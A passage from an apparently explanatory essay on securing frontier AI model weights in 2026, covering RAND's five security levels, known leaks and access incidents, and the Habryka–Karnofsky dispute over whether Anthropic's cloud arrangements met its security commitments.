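An American executive order of June 2026 took a different approach. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The test measures how dangerous a model is, not how much the country depends on it, so it is closer to Clinton's non-proliferation framing than to Anthropic's critical infrastructure framing. But the order is also partly meant to protect infrastructure. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which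 developers can work with the government on early-access arrangements that strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Developers can also give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before the planned release to trusted partners.

### Using the models to defend infrastructure

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Mythos to identify which flaws defenders should fix first (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic followed on October 8 with its Cyber Mission, which it said would start with open-source software and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and waterworks (Anthropic, 2026).

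Anthropic supplies models, engineers and research on attackers to companies that already protect such equipment, including Dragos and Rockwell Automation. These companies look for flaws in their customers' systems and fix them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that Anthropic has also offered models and technical support to more than half the American states. A free scanning service for open-source projects sends its reports without human review to save time, so some findings may be wrong.

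The company acknowledged that earlier work with Mythos had uncovered many vulnerabilities without reducing the risk enough, and that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, pointed out that nobody had explained how the partners would test and install repairs without interrupting a utility's service. A waterworks may reasonably leave a known flaw in place for months because fixing it means turning off the water. During those months, the waterworks is at much greater risk if attackers have a model as good as the one that found the flaw.

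Using AI to defend infrastructure may also make the weights harder to guard. Some operators keep their control systems off the internet, so a model on Anthropic's servers could not reach them directly. The operator would have to bring data out for analysis or have a copy of the model on site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say one use of confidential computing is to run a model on a customer's premises without revealing its weights to the customer. Each such site would hold another copy of the weights outside the developer's own buildings.

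## Can weights be kept from a determined attacker?

Each copy of a model's weights outside the developer's own buildings adds to the many ways a thief could already steal them. RAND's researchers counted about 40 distinct ways in their 2023 report and 38 in the final version of May 2024. Some exploit flaws in software, while others rely on bribed employees, insecure suppliers or a break-in. How well a developer must guard against them depends on who the attacker is, so RAND also defined five security levels, each for a more capable attacker than the last.

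### RAND's five levels

Jeffrey Ladish explained the levels in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. At the time he ran Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI, and he had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals making random attempts |
| 2 | Opportunists, such as ransomware gangs |
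| 3 | Fairly well-resourced groups that do not work for a state |
| 4 | Less capable states, or a leading state with more important targets |
| 5 | A leading state that makes this theft a priority |

Despite the similar name, this is a different scale from Anthropic's AI Safety Levels.

Ladish's informed guess was that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. Even level 3 would have been an achievement for some much larger firms. In 2022 Lapsus$, a hacking group he described as not far from a bunch of teenagers, stole source code from Nvidia and the login details of 71,000 employees. The group got in by deceiving people and needed no advanced tools.

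He thought AI companies would eventually need level 5, because leading states would probably make them a priority. Nobody knew how to reach that level. Anthropic (2026) later quoted RAND's judgement that level 5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Ladish took from RAND that the necessary research might take five years, and guessed that the whole effort would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent this much alone would fall behind its rivals. He thought commercial incentives might get companies to level 3, perhaps to level 4, and that the rest would need government help. Sella Nevo had this gap in mind when he warned in 2023 that developers were "not on track".

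But Ladish also called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety, because it requires a lot of engineering but no new fundamental science. Anthropic built up its own security team quickly. In 2022 the team was Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time. Two years later Clinton was leading a few dozen people, and the company planned to double that number soon.

### Has anyone stolen a closed frontier model?

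In the same talk, Ladish said he expected that states had already stolen weights, though models at the time were too weak for this to be catastrophic. He had no direct evidence and argued from the history of espionage. Chinese hackers took many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion, by first breaking into its less secure contractors. He also believed that victims never detect most state attacks, because most of the targets in leaked US National Security Agency files do not appear in any public account of a breach.

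Almost three years later, no leading developer of closed models appears to have reported the theft of its weights. The known leaks involved lesser models, including Meta's first Llama and an older, unpublished model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had put a compressed version of the Mistral model online in January 2024. The customer already had the file, so the leak didn't require hacking Mistral.

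Outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but they took no weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos for about two weeks, but they did not get into Anthropic's core networks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip, after the contractors' way in had been open for several weeks. Anthropic presumably watches its weights more closely than its API keys, and it would need to, because several weeks could be long enough to copy a model even through a slow connection.

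The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A state that stole a model would have good reason to use it secretly, and a developer that noticed the theft would not always have to tell the public. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, treats a weight theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes removing that condition, so that any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights would count.

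The F-35 comparison is somewhat too pessimistic, because someone stealing weights has to get the whole file out unnoticed, while every stolen drawing of the fighter is useful to a spy. But weights are also more exposed than the fighter's plans were, because AI developers have to keep working copies in data centres around the world to serve the public.

Specialists disagree about how pessimistic to be. In *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's former head of policy research (Brundage) and a security engineer at Meta (Rohlf) discussed, among other topics, the debate over "AI security doomerism". Ladish's talk itself offers some grounds for optimism. Software makers have made ordinary computers much harder to hack since 2000. Advanced states can still break into almost any target, but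 they have to choose their targets because finding an unknown flaw costs them millions of dollars and they may lose it the first time they use it. This protects most companies fairly well, but it protects a frontier developer less because its weights are likely to be among the targets worth the expense.

### The dispute over cloud companies

An attacker who owns the building where weights are stored does not need an unknown software flaw to steal them. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* there. He argued that weights are at most as safe as the compute providers that hold them.

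Anthropic's policy at the time listed "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Claude through their clouds in many regions, so Habryka inferred that many of their ordinary data centres held copies of its weights. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff would have practically unlimited physical access to the machines. Anthropic's paper on confidential computing described the protections needed against people with such access, and Habryka took it as a sign that the cloud providers did not yet have them all. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, though he did not consider the choice especially reckless.

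The weakest part of this argument is Habryka's assumptions about the data centres, because he was reasoning from public information and could not know what Anthropic had agreed with its providers. He was even more tentative in a postscript about Microsoft, whose partnership with Anthropic had been announced that day. He understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than those of Google and Amazon, and guessed that many attackers well below the level of states could now access the weights, but wrote that he was "really not confident of this".

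Clinton opened an account on the forum to reply. He thanked Habryka for "holding us accountable" and wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including clouds. He could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked him by email whether this meant that even a cloud provider's executives could not extract the weights. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered very briefly that the May 2025 policy revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern, and added a few remarks off the record.

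Clinton's public answer and his email are compatible, since Anthropic can apply the same protections everywhere without designing them to stop a provider's executives. But anyone who read only the public answer could easily have taken it as an assurance that the protections would stop those executives.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, told Habryka that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable. With models of this level, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups. He thought that keeping out most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that danger, and that possible theft by a cloud company added little to it.

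The argument then turned to what "insider" meant. Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors too. Karnofsky thought it natural to include anyone with authorised access, whoever employed them, and cited a CISA definition. A commenter who searched RAND's report found that its discussions of insiders were almost always about employees.

The policy defined a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka estimated that this covered 2,000 to 3,000 people if staff at the providers counted. He and the people he had consulted had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who did. He had read the definition as requiring authorisation, and even after asking around, he was not sure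 why it was worded differently.

That answer narrowed the exclusion but revived Habryka's complaint. On Karnofsky's reading, a data centre manager who can walk up to the machines but has no authorised access to the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so ASL-3 security has to stop that manager. Karnofsky's impression was that it did, though he said that this was not his call and that he did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security. Habryka still thought it unlikely that ASL-3 security would stop such a manager.

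Habryka also estimated about a 50% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that one of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the scandal that would follow to the one over Volkswagen's falsified emissions tests. These estimates were guesses without data, and they may be too high for Amazon and Google, which are large investors in Anthropic and partly own it. The year has now passed without public sign of an attempt, as one would expect whether the true chance was 6% or nearly zero.

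Outsiders still do not know whether a provider's staff could copy the weights, because that depends on arrangements Anthropic keeps confidential. The exchange also left Habryka and Karnofsky disagreeing about what the policy had promised. Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would side with him. Karnofsky remained unconvinced that his own reading was the unusual one, but he said he would push for a clarification or revision in the policy's next version.

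### Would better security be good for the world?

Habryka was arguing that companies should follow their safety policies as written. He did not know whether good security at Anthropic was good or bad for the world, and one commenter gave two reasons it might be bad. If competitors can steal a model that cost $100 billion to train, a company will hesitate to train it, and the race to build more powerful AI may slow down. Theft would also let other governments inspect a model they feared was a threat to them. The commenter called bad security "the poor man's auditing agreement" but admitted that it was a terrible way to audit anyone.

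This objection to Clinton's thesis is more fundamental than doubts about whether security can work, because it denies that success would help. Ladish had given a reason to reject it the year before. A government or company willing to steal a model is probably under great pressure to catch up, so it is unlikely to adopt the careful procedures that the original developer planned and may instead train the model further as fast as it can. The possibility of theft might make the leading developer hesitate, but an actual theft would give the model to someone with less patience for safety work. The commenter's argument also depends on developers expecting theft, and their spending on ever larger models suggests that this fear does not hold them back much.

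### What Anthropic promises now

The next version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026) dropped the list of attackers and the accompanying definitions instead of clarifying who counts as an insider. Karnofsky had already said during the dispute that so much specific detail was probably a bad idea. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. The matching recommendation to the industry is to take precautions against "opportunistic theft", a lower bar than the old list set.

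The policy sets a much higher standard for models that can automate AI research, whose developers should be able to withstand attacks by leading states. In version 3.4, Anthropic expects this to take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". But RAND's level 4 holds off a leading state only while that state has more important targets, and models that automate AI research would be among the most important targets in the world. Anthropic's stated aim therefore seems to call for level 5. The policy makes one exception for states and companies that have joined a credible safety regime, which need not be treated as threats to each other's weights, but no such regime exists yet.

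Anthropic has reached the threshold at which this recommendation applies. It said so in an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, basing this on the progress it expects from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to meet level 4. Its own plan for this stage includes researching stronger security and keeping central records of AI development, which AI systems search for signs of intruders or disloyal insiders, but the plan does not specify a RAND level. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised to delay its models until it could make a strong safety case, but only if it had a clear lead. If all its competitors had strong protections, it would delay until its own matched theirs.

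If Anthropic publishes a significantly redacted risk report on models that reach the threshold, an external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment of it. That reviewer might be able to judge some of what Clinton could not discuss on the forum.

Anthropic wrote in its public roadmap that it may one day be a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers". In May 2026 it was sceptical that networks cut off from the outside world would be feasible within one to two years, the same period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototypes of such isolated environments and run its own workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It planned to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes lacked matching physical security, the protection that mattered most in Habryka's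 scenario.

Anthropic has added the physical security of its own data centres to its goals as it builds more of them. It will no longer depend on a cloud company's staff there, but it will have to vet and watch the workers itself. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of its planned security improvements by July 1, 2027, nearly eight months after it announced that it had reached the threshold.
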